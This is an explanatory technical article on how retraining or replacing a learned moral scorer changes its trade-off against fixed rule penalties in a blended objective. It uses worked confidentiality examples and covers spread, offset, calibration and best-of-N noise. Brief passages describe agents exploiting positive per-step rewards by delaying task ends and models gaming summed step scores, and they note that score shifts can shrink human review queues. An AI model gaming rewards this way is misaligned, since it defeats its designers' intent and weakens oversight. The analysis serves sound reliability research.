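# How retraining or replacing a learned moral scorer shifts its trade-off against fixed rule penalties

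## The blended objective and where the moral score gets its scale

Some AI systems use a formula to give each possible action a total number of points, then take the action with the highest total. In a *blended objective*, the total has two parts. A *learned moral scorer*, which is a trained model, gives each action or answer a number for how morally good it is. *Rule penalties* subtract a fixed number of points whenever an action breaks a stated rule, such as one against revealing what a user has said in confidence. A developer can use the total to choose between actions directly, or as the reward during training, so that the system learns to favour actions or answers with high totals.

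Designers combine the two parts because each has a weakness. Written rules are predictable and easy to audit, but nobody can write enough of them, and a rule that is sensible in most cases will sometimes require the wrong action. A learned scorer generalises from examples of human judgement, so it covers situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but its mistakes are hard to foresee for the same reason.

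Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report from their work at OpenAI that raters who lack precise instructions may fall back on their own views. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score, can learn such habits from its training data. Mu and colleagues therefore added a weighted sum of rule-based terms to the reward model's score. Most of these terms are estimated probabilities that a statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains judgmental language. In human evaluation, a language model trained on this total scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and answering harmless requests, against 91.7 for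 a model trained with human safety labels and 95.8 for a model trained for helpfulness alone.

Their reward model scored helpfulness rather than morality, and their rule terms could add points as well as subtract them. Otherwise, the arithmetic is the same as in a blended objective. The available measurements of score scale also come from reward models of this kind, not from moral scorers inside blended objectives. They apply to a moral scorer to the extent that its developer trains it the same way, on comparisons between answers.

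### The objective and its break-even point

For an action a, the total is

U(a) = w·m(a) − Σₖ λₖ·vₖ(a)

Here m(a) is the moral score of action a, and w is the weight the designer puts on it. The penalty for breaking rule k is λₖ, and vₖ(a) is 1 if the action breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

Suppose the system must choose between an action b that breaks one rule and an action c that breaks none. It takes b when U(b) is greater than U(c), which means

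w·m(b) − λ > w·m(c)

and, after rearranging,

w·[m(b) − m(c)] > λ

Violating a rule raises the blended objective when w times the moral-score gap exceeds the penalty λ. Equivalently, the gap must exceed λ/w, which is the penalty in points of moral score.

Suppose a user has confided something to an assistant, and another person may come to harm if it stays secret. The assistant can disclose the confidence to prevent the harm, or keep it and urge the user to speak. The designer has set w = 1 and λ = 3.

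| Option | Moral score | Rule violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the confidence | 4.2 | 1 | 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 |
| Keep it and urge the user to speak | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

The assistant keeps the confidence, which scores 2.2 against 1.2 for disclosure. The moral scorer alone rates disclosure 2.0 points higher, but the rule penalty of 3 points leaves it 1 point behind. The moral scores affect this choice only through their difference, so scores of 104.2 and 102.2 would have led to the same decision.

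The formula treats vₖ as exact, but in real systems it may be wrong. Mu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each statement about an answer was true, and its average accuracy on a hand-labelled set ranged from 43.8% for the smallest model they tried to 93.6% for the largest. Replacing the model that detects violations can therefore change the rule penalty in the total as well. The confidentiality case avoids this complication because disclosure clearly breaks the rule.

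### Nominal and effective exchange rates

The ratio λ/w is the *nominal exchange rate*, the number of moral-score points on the current scorer's scale that offset one rule violation. In the confidentiality case it is 3. Anyone can read it off the configuration file, and it changes only if someone edits a weight or a penalty.

The size of a point depends on the scorer. If a replacement scorer ranks every case as the old one did but returns numbers twice as large, the nominal exchange rate is still 3. However, 3 new points correspond to only 1.5 old ones, so the penalty for a violation is effectively halved. The *effective exchange rate* expresses this penalty in a unit that does not change with the scorer. The old scorer's points can serve as the unit, which is convenient for comparing two versions but carries over the old scorer's errors. Human judgements of what is at stake in each case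 take more work to collect, but they remain meaningful after several replacements.

The distinction matters in any *scorer swap*, where a team installs a retrained or different scorer but leaves the weights, penalties and thresholds unchanged. Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to the particular reward model they were going to use in training, with a loss that falls to zero once the better of two answers beats the worse by at least one point in total. The procedure does not guarantee that these weights will order answers the same way with another reward model, whose gaps between scores may be wider or narrower.

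### How preference training produces a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one on a consistent scale. Developers therefore usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model takes the prompt and one answer as input and computes a single number, often from its internal state at the end of the text. Training adjusts the model so that chosen answers receive higher numbers than rejected ones.

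The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m(A) − m(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

For each labelled pair, the training loss is −ln σ(m(chosen) − m(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. When the two scores are equal, σ gives a probability of one half. As the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's, σ approaches 1 and the loss shrinks.

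Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and hence the loss, unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data therefore determine the scores only up to such a shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. For example, a moral scorer could score all answers about medical secrets around 5 and all answers about workplace gossip around −2, and no comparison in its training set would contradict this.

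*ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition that the difference between two items' scores is meaningful only if a chain of comparisons links them. Some developers set the level of the scores by convention. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley-Terry scores to the attempts of software-writing agents, re-centres the scores after every iteration, on the grounds that later steps use only their relative values.

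### What sets the size of the gaps

Multiplying all scores by two is a different matter, because it changes the predicted probabilities. The labels therefore say something about the scale, and a short calculation shows what. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers A to B, and let g be the gap between the two scores. The average loss over those raters is

−p·ln σ(g) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−g)

The slope of this expression in g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for the gap gives

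g = ln[p/(1 − p)]

which is the logarithm of the odds. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result. Whenever some set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent the preferences in the data, the best fit reproduces the preference probabilities for the pairs that the data compare.

| Raters who prefer A | Odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
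| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

If 75% of raters agree on which option in a pair is better, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If the developer then rewrites the rating instructions so that raters make fewer mistakes, and agreement rises to 90%, the gap becomes ln 9, or 2.20. Cleaner labels alone have doubled the gap, although neither option has become morally better or worse. The same doubling would raise the 2.0-point gap in the confidentiality case to 4.0, which exceeds the penalty of 3.

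The reason is that the scores are measured in units of rater noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which raters perceive quality with random noise, and shows that Bradley-Terry fixes the scale of that noise at 1. If the true difference between two options is d and the noise has scale s, the trained scorer gives them scores that differ by d/s. Halving the noise doubles this gap, and a rise from 75% to 90% agreement corresponds to exactly that change. If it happened on every pair, the *spread* of the scores, measured by their standard deviation, would double too. But real instructions help more with some pairs than with others. If raters split evenly on a pair because their values differ, its gap will stay near zero however clear the instructions become.

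If the scorer in the confidentiality case came from Bradley-Terry training, its gap of 2.0 would correspond to about 88% of raters finding disclosure morally better. The designer's penalty of λ = 3 would correspond to about 95%, so the assistant would disclose only when more than about 95% of raters favoured disclosure, however severe the harm. The penalty would therefore set a threshold on rater agreement, even if the designer chose it with severity in mind. A minor harm that everyone recognises can produce a wider gap than a grave one over which raters disagree.

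The gaps also become unstable when preferences are close to unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two hypothetical models, trained on the same data, whose learned probabilities for one comparison differ slightly through chance or settings. One model learns 0.9999 and the other 0.9801, so both predict that nearly everyone prefers the same answer. These probabilities correspond to gaps of about 9.2 and 3.9, which differ by more than the whole penalty in the confidentiality case.

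The calculation so far assumes many raters per pair. Preference data often hold only one label per pair, so the recorded agreement is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. A flexible model that orders such a pair correctly can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two scores. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2, and 0.02 at 4. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* for losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Once a model orders all its training examples correctly, multiplying its scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite optimum exists. Examples that the model orders incorrectly limit the scale, because their loss grows in proportion to it.

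Something outside the labels then has to stop the growth. *Regularisation*, an extra term in the loss that penalises large values, can do this. Afsharrad and colleagues put such a term on their thresholds, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* also regularises its fit. Stopping training early can also limit the gaps before they grow further. The strength of the regularisation and the length of training therefore both affect how many points a given moral difference is worth, though neither has anything to do with morality.

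The form of the loss also affects the moral score's scale. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a soft-label method that assigns target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference, which users choose by hand. By the formula above, the loss for a pair in the strongest category is lowest at a gap of 2.94. A moral scorer trained to those targets would therefore give a gap just below a penalty of 3 even on its clearest comparisons. Changing the top target from 0.95 to 0.96 would raise the ideal gap to 3.18, just above the penalty.

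The choice of pairs that raters compare also affects the scores. When human preferences do not fit a single scale, training still settles on some set of scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, for weak preferences, these scores are a compromise weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Two teams could consult raters with identical views and get different gaps between scores because one sampled more comparisons about privacy.

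### Attempts to control the margins

Researchers noticed that the scale of reward models' scores is only loosely constrained before anyone linked this to rule penalties. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual ranking loss widens the gap between two answers' scores without constraint, even when the answers hardly differ. The paper adds a cap on this gap that is tighter for pairs of similar answers. With the best version of the method, accuracy rose only slightly, from 54.9% to 56.5% on dialogue and from 72.2% to 72.6% on summarisation.

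Their plots of the uncapped scorers are more informative about a blended objective. With the same training recipe but different data, margins reached about 0.4 on dialogue and 3 or 4 on summarisation. A penalty of 3 would have outweighed any margin on dialogue, but not every margin on summarisation.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the source of this growth inside the models. The reward models it studied compute a score by multiplying the hidden state, an internal representation of the answer, by a final layer of weights. During training, the final layer stayed roughly the same size, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers kept growing. This supports the view that longer training widens the gaps between scores.

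Hong and colleagues' remedy is *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, which penalises the total of all scores in each training batch. As printed, the formula adds up the scores and then squares the total. It therefore keeps the average near zero but limits the spread only indirectly, since scores of +10 and −10 cancel and incur no penalty. Hong and colleagues found that hidden states varied less in size with this method, but they did not show that it gives two separately trained scorers the same spread, which a fixed rule penalty would require.

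Such changes are hard to detect from accuracy figures. On RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, overall accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 70.2% at every strength of the regulariser, including none. But accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%.

Afsharrad and colleagues changed only the loss, keeping the data and the base model the same. The plain Bradley-Terry scorer misordered 433 test pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Their graded-label version misordered 282, by 0.5 points on average and never by more than 2.5. Part of that fall may reflect a change of scale rather than better judgement, because the two models' points need not be the same size. Either way, the difference is large in practice if each rule violation carries a fixed penalty of 3, because the plain scorer's worst errors could outweigh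 six violations, while none of the graded-label scorer's errors could outweigh even one.

### Why scorers get replaced

This becomes a problem when the scorer changes after the designer has set w and λ, and in practice scorers are often retrained or replaced. Mu and colleagues describe a production setting in which developers periodically retrain a model to meet an updated specification of its behaviour, and they warn that human safety data go out of date as guidelines, model capabilities and user behaviour change. One of their own reward models, trained on outdated safety data, led to a system that refused too many harmless requests. New labels for a moral scorer will often come with revised instructions, which change how much raters agree.

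Developers usually build a scorer on top of an existing language model, so they also often retrain it when a stronger base model appears. Hong and colleagues measured hidden states with a typical size of around 180 in a Qwen model and around 92 in a Llama model, both with about 3 billion parameters. Two base models can therefore start from quite different internal scales, and the training loss does little to bring those scales together once the scorer ranks the pairs correctly. The hidden-state sizes do not translate directly into score gaps, because the direction of the hidden state matters too.

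Sometimes a team has to replace its scorer. If the scorer runs on a model hosted by another company, as is common when a general language model serves as the judge, the provider may retire that version when it chooses. The team can then no longer run the old scorer on new cases, and any comparison with it has to rely on scores saved beforehand.

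## How changes in spread, mean, calibration and noise move the exchange rate

A retrained or replaced scorer can differ from the old one in several ways at once. Its scores may be more spread out, higher or lower on average, more confident, or noisier. It may also rank some options differently, which is a change of judgement rather than of scale. The cases below take these changes one at a time and use the formula for the blended objective to derive their effect on the effective exchange rate, which is how much moral score it takes to offset a violation. The scores are invented, not measured from working systems. Unless stated otherwise, w = 1 and λ = 3, as in the confidentiality case.

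### Spread

Suppose the new scorer m′ multiplies every old score by a positive number α and adds a constant β:

m′(a) = α·m(a) + β

The system breaks the rule when w·[m′(b) − m′(c)] > λ. Both new scores contain β, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

m(b) − m(c) > λ/(w·α)

The effective exchange rate is therefore λ/(wα), measured in the old scorer's points, while the nominal rate stays at λ/w. With α = 1.8 and β = 0, the confidentiality case changes as follows.

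| Option | Old score | Old total | New score | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the confidence | 4.2 | 1.2 | 7.56 | 4.56 |
| Keep it and urge the user to speak | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The assistant now discloses the confidence. The new scorer ranks every pair of options as the old one did, but the fixed penalty for a violation is now equivalent to 1.67 old points, down from 3.

A *decision flip* is a case in which the agent chooses differently after a swap while everything else stays the same. Here the flips are the cases in which the old scorer rated the rule-breaking option between 1.67 and 3 points higher. Smaller gaps still do not outweigh the penalty, and the agent was already breaking the rule when the gap was larger. If α is below 1, the gap needed to outweigh the penalty grows instead. At α = 0.5 it is 6 points on the old scale, so the agent stops breaking the rule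 when the gap is between 3 and 6.

The number of flips depends on how many cases fall in that band. If the old gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the agent breaks the rule in 6.7% of cases before the swap and in 20% after it. If the standard deviation is 1, the rate rises from 0.13% to 4.8%, about 35 times as high. The proportional increase can therefore be largest for a rule that the agent hardly ever broke.

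Ranking tests cannot detect a uniform change in the scorer's scale. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves error-free comparisons between courses of action unchanged. Noisy choices can determine the scale, as in Bradley-Terry training, but only if the noise has exactly the form that the learning method assumes. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

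Skalse and colleagues regard this ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decisions. That condition holds when decisions depend only on the moral scorer, because the same option scores highest at any positive α. In a blended objective, the penalty stays at 3 while the scores grow or shrink, so the decision can change.

Measurements on reward models give some idea of how large such changes can be. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models on the same 99,926 pairs with the same base model, using five training objectives. For each objective, they compared ordinary labels with three kinds of soft label, which assign the preferred answer a probability below 1. For every objective and soft label, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that objective's ordinary-label reference, but the average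 gap between two answers' scores shrank to between 78% and 93% of the reference. If this were entirely a uniform change of scale, a penalty of 3 would be equivalent to between 3.2 and 3.9 points on the reference scorer's scale.

Two of the soft-label methods used the same set of target probabilities but assigned them to different pairs. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, the gaps were 90% of the reference when each probability stayed with its original pair and 82% after Lin and colleagues shuffled them. A summary of the labels would not have revealed this difference. The change was also not always uniform. With the APLOT objective, the soft-label scorer reacted less to edits in an answer's wording or formatting than a rescaled copy of the reference did. A single α therefore only approximates the effect of retraining.

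The measure of spread also matters when a team estimates α. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies their variance by the square of that constant, so an α of 1.8 would appear as a factor of 3.24 in a report of variances.

### Mean

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between two scored options, so a new scorer that adds 1 point to everything changes nothing in the confidentiality case.

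This cancellation removes much of the variation between training runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On safety prompts, the median variance across the ten models was 5.14 for the preferred answer's score and 0.85 for the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores (standard deviations of about 2.3 and 0.9 points). An offset that does not affect the choice between two scored options can still change decisions if another number in the system does not move with the scores.

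#### An unscored default

A designer may give "do nothing" a total of 0 without ever passing it to the moral scorer. Take a rule-breaking action with a moral score of 2.5. Its total is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the assistant refuses. A new scorer that adds 1 point to every action gives it 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the assistant goes ahead. The condition for breaking the rule has become

m(b) > λ/w − β

so the price has fallen from 3 old points to 2. The offset also affects actions that break no rule. One that scored −0.5 used to lose to doing nothing and now wins, so the assistant becomes readier to act in general.

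Bradley-Terry training gives 0 no meaning, so comparing its scores with a default of 0 is arbitrary. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) anchors the scale by letting labellers reject every answer. Its reward model learns the log-odds that a labeller would choose an answer over rejecting them all, so a score above 0 means that the answer is more likely to be acceptable than not.

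Even this anchor can move during data preparation. If Q is the share of labelled cases in which people choose an answer or the outside option, and H is the corresponding share after a team has resampled the data, the scores shift by

β = ln(H_answer/Q_answer) − ln(H_outside/Q_outside)

Suppose labellers see one answer at a time and reject it 80% of the time, and an engineer resamples the data so that acceptances and rejections are equally common. The shift is ln(0.5/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.8) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Against a default of 0, the effective penalty for a violation would fall from 3 points to 1.61. Rho and Lee advise against such rebalancing for this reason, although it is a common way to handle uneven data.

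They also point out that people's standard of acceptability depends on the prompt and is stricter for factual questions than for creative tasks. Ordinary preference training doesn't determine the scorer's offset for each prompt, so if the default is unscored, a new scorer could make the fixed penalties deter violations less on some topics and more on others.

#### Plans of different lengths

Some agents score every step of a plan and add up the scores, so the offset is counted once per step. For plans b and c, with n(b) and n(c) steps, this changes the difference between their totals by w·β·[n(b) − n(c)].

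Suppose disclosure takes two steps that score 2.6 each, while the patient alternative takes five steps of talking with the user that score 0.5 each. After the fixed penalty of 3, disclosure totals 5.2 − 3 = 2.2 and the patient plan totals 2.5, so the agent stays patient. If a new scorer lowers every step by 0.2, disclosure totals 1.8 and the patient plan 1.5, so the agent discloses. Raising every step's score would have favoured patience. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the rule-breaking plan is shorter, as it often will be when a rule blocks a shortcut.

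Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from expert demonstrations, has documented the same mechanism. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observe that many methods implicitly give a reward of 0 once a task has ended. If every earlier step earns a positive reward, the agent gains by delaying the end of the task.

In the example, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, with learned rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. An agent can instead take the first step, step back for a reward of 0, and then follow the full route, collecting the first reward twice. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the direct route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

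*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested how the sign of the reward affects agents in simulated navigation tasks. Agents with all-positive rewards failed every task and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when an episode could end only in success. When episodes could also end in other ways, negative rewards made them shorter but less often successful. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates this effect with two versions of one environment, one with a reward of +1 per step and the other with −1. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version. Neither study involved moral scores, but rewards add up over steps in the same way.

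Language models can exploit summed scores too. In a training example in *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the scores of reasoning steps made "thinking" steps more likely because they tended to score high. The paper's proposed method relies mainly on the lowest-scoring step. If a moral plan's score were that of its worst step, β would cancel again because it would shift every plan's score equally.

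#### Absolute thresholds

A threshold on the moral score behaves like an unscored default. Suppose the system considers a rule-breaking action only if its moral score is at least T = 5, whatever the totals are. Disclosure scores 4.2 and does not qualify, but a new scorer that adds 1 point raises it to 5.2, which qualifies. If the new scorer multiplies old scores by α and adds β, the threshold is equivalent to an old score of (T − β)/α, so a change in spread also moves it. With α = 1.8 and β = 0, an old score of 2.78 is enough to qualify.

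Offsets can also weaken human oversight. If a team sends every action with a moral score below 1 to a reviewer, an upward shift of 1 point removes all actions with old scores between 0 and 1 from the review queue. Reviewers would see fewer actions even though the actions were no better.

### Calibration

Some scorers return a probability, such as the probability that people would judge an action acceptable. *Calibration* is how closely these probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a scorer is well calibrated, people should accept about 80% of the actions it rates at 0.8.

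A neural classifier usually computes the log-odds of its answer, called the *logit*, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function σ. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Engineers use this adjustment, called *temperature scaling*, to correct overconfident or underconfident scorers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which class a classifier predicts. But a blended objective compares a difference between probabilities with a fixed penalty, and temperature scaling can change the outcome.

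Take w = 1 and a penalty of 0.3. If a new scorer doubles every logit, an old probability p becomes

p′ = p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]

In a disputed case about confidentiality, a user has confided to the assistant that he drinks too much, and his sister asks about it. Telling her scores 0.70 and declining scores 0.45. In an emergency that also involves confidentiality, the user is unconscious after taking a drug. Naming the drug to paramedics scores 0.99, and calling them without naming it scores 0.65.

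| Case | Scorer | Disclose | Keep the confidence | Gap | Decision at a penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Old | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Keep |
| Disputed | New | 0.845 | 0.401 | 0.44 | Disclose |
| Emergency | Old | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.34 | Disclose |
| Emergency | New | 0.9999 | 0.775 | 0.22 | Keep |

Doubling the logits makes the assistant break the rule in the disputed case but obey it in the emergency. It pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which widens small gaps between about 0.26 and 0.74 and shrinks them outside that range. A small gap doubles at 0.5, but near 0.9 it keeps only about 27% of its size.

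The lead that the rule-breaking option needs to offset its penalty therefore depends on how acceptable the rule-keeping option is. The next table gives this lead in the old scorer's probabilities.

| Old probability of the rule-keeping option | Lead needed before | Lead needed after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | Out of reach |

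The last row holds because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once the rule-keeping option scores more than 0.70, no violation can beat it by 0.3. The new scorer reaches 0.70 when the old probability is only about 0.604. Above that point the penalty acts as an absolute ban, even though the designer meant a large enough gain in score to outweigh it.

In practice, temperature scaling often shrinks the logits instead, because modern classifiers tend to be overconfident. Both outcomes then reverse, so the assistant stops disclosing in the disputed case and starts disclosing in the emergency.

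The size of the correction depends on the labelled examples used to fit it. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the scorer classifies all of them correctly, the best-fitting multiplier has no finite value. A team that calibrated a moral scorer only on easy cases could therefore push its probabilities almost to 0 and 1. The gap between two options would then be near 0 if they were on the same side of 0.5 and near 1 if they were on opposite sides, so almost any penalty between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding multipliers above 1 as a simple safeguard.

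A more accurate scorer is not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a network's size, normalisation and regularisation strongly affect its calibration, and that calibration can get worse while classification improves.

Accuracy and calibration can also move in different directions when the kind of input changes. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on English summaries and on translations into French, Spanish and German. They measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Translating only the prompts reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3% but also lowered calibration error from 14.5% to 10.8%. Translating only the answers reduced accuracy to 65.7% and raised calibration error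 to 20.0%. If a moral scorer behaved similarly, the same penalty could offset different amounts of moral score in different languages, even if the scorer itself did not change.

The effect is simpler when a language model serves as judge and chooses between two actions. If it picks the rule-breaking action with probability p and the other with 1 − p, the gap between them is 2p − 1. At a penalty of 0.3, the system breaks the rule when p exceeds 0.65. Doubling the logits raises a probability of 0.58 to 0.65, so the system now breaks the rule whenever the original judge's probability was above 0.58. In this set-up, a more decisive judge always lets the system break the rule on a weaker original preference.

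Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, estimated how likely 22 language models were to choose the rule-breaking action in moral dilemmas, posing each dilemma 60 times with varied wording and option order. For 19 of the models, the median probability was below 0.5. At most providers, newer releases were more rule-abiding than older ones, often with probabilities below 0.25, so installing a newer judge could make violations rarer. Greater decisiveness, which scales up the logits, might explain part of this trend, since it pushes a probability of 0.4 further down. But it cannot move a probability across 0.5, so where a new judge crosses that line, its judgement has changed too.

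Sauter and Schirmer also added details to the dilemmas, such as making the person at risk a family member instead of a stranger. Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. A shift of more than 10 points would move a case from 0.55 past the threshold of 0.65. When they compared models with people on 20 scenarios, the models that agreed best with human judgements on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did when details were added. A new judge that passes an agreement test could therefore still produce a different exchange rate in particular contexts.

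When recalibration flips a decision, the old decision may have been the mistaken one. If a designer chose a penalty of 0.3 to mean 30 percentage points of public acceptance, it has that meaning only when the probabilities are calibrated. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives a formula for the expected benefit that a decision-maker loses through miscalibrated probabilities. The argument is weaker if the designer arrived at 0.3 by trial and error with the old scorer, because the penalty may then have compensated for that scorer's miscalibration.

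### Noise

Every learned score contains some error, and part of that error would change if the team repeated the training. If the true moral gap in the confidentiality case is 2 points, disclosure should lose by 1 point, and it wins only if the scorer overrates it by more than that. If the error in its score is normally distributed around 0, disclosure wins 2.3% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 16% of the time when it is 1.0.

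These figures assume that the scorer rates the rule-keeping option without error. If that score has an independent error of the same size, the standard deviation of the gap grows by a factor of √2, and the 16% becomes 24%. Errors that shift both options' scores by the same amount cancel out, as an offset does.

Noise can also prevent violations that the designer would have accepted. If the true gap is 4, disclosure should win by 1 point, but an error with a standard deviation of 1.0 makes it lose 16% of the time. When there is only one option of each kind, a violation still wins half the time at a true gap of 3, so the typical exchange rate stays the same, but individual decisions become less predictable. If the designer set the penalty high enough to prevent most violations, the total number still usually rises, because more cases lie just below the break-even point than just above it.

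#### Choosing among many candidates

The typical price does change when a system generates many candidates and picks the one with the highest total, a method known as *best-of-N sampling*. Suppose 16 rule-breaking candidates compete with one rule-keeping option, each with a true gap of 2 and an independent error. If q is the chance that a single candidate wins by error, the chance that at least one does is

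1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

| Standard deviation of the error | One candidate | 16 candidates | True gap at which a violation wins half the time, with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 31% | 2.14 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 94% | 1.28 |

At the higher noise level, the advantage a violation needs to offset the penalty falls from 3 points to 1.28, even though the spread, mean and penalty haven't changed. This result depends heavily on the candidates' errors being independent. If the scorer overrates disclosure in general, all 16 candidates share one error, and the chance of a violation stays at 2.3% or 16%, depending on the noise level. Adding more rule-keeping candidates would also make a violation less likely, because the best of them would benefit from lucky errors too.

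Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The option with the highest estimate is likely to have been overestimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to pick the best treatment in a randomised experiment, derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

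It also distinguishes overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong winner. Picking the treatment with the highest estimate can still be a good policy even when that estimate is too high. In a blended objective, the overestimate does more damage when the best rule-breaking candidate's score is inflated and the rule-keeping option's is not, because the inflation then offsets part of the fixed penalty.

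Rho and Lee measured a related effect with reward models. They counted how often best-of-N sampling returned an unacceptable answer, and the count more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32.

A scorer can perform well on average and still have this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data, yet none of the benefit it predicts for the chosen decisions is real. The optimiser selects decisions from the few regions where data are sparse and the model is badly wrong. Rule-breaking actions may be such a region for a moral scorer if its training examples consist mostly of ordinary behaviour.

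One response is to mark down options whose scores are uncertain. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule that subtracts c times the error's standard deviation from each estimate before choosing the highest. If c were 0.5 and only the disclosure score had error, with a standard deviation of 1.0, disclosure would have to be overrated by 1.5 points to win, and its chance of winning would fall from 16% to 6.7%. The same deduction would also make justified violations rarer.

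Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the least reliable score. A method that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a method that allowed for it. Allowing for uncertainty requires an estimate of the error for each option, which a single score does not provide.

Noise also complicates estimates of α because it adds to the spread. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 2 and almost no error, and the new scorer adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the new scores have a standard deviation of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5. A team could mistake this increase for an α of 1.25, even though a given moral difference is still worth the same number of points.

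### Several rules that share one scorer

An assistant usually has more than one rule, each with its own penalty λₖ. The threshold for breaking rule k, meaning the number of points needed to offset its penalty, is λₖ/(wα). Since w and α are the same for every rule, a change in the scorer's spread multiplies every threshold by 1/α. When the alternative is an unscored default, an upward offset instead lowers every threshold by the same number of points. The table below compares these two effects with the effect of choosing among 16 noisy rule-breaking candidates.

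| Rule | Old price | Spread, α = 1.8 | Offset, β = 1, with an unscored default | Noise of 1.0, with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not give unrequested advice | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Do not reveal a confidence | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.28 |
| Do not deceive the user | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.28 |

With the wider spread, the moral gain needed to outweigh each rule's penalty falls by 44%. The offset reduces it by two thirds for unrequested advice but by only a ninth for deception, so minor rules are the first to lose most of their force. In the noise column, the value for unrequested advice is negative, which means the system would give such advice more often than not even when it was morally slightly worse than staying silent.

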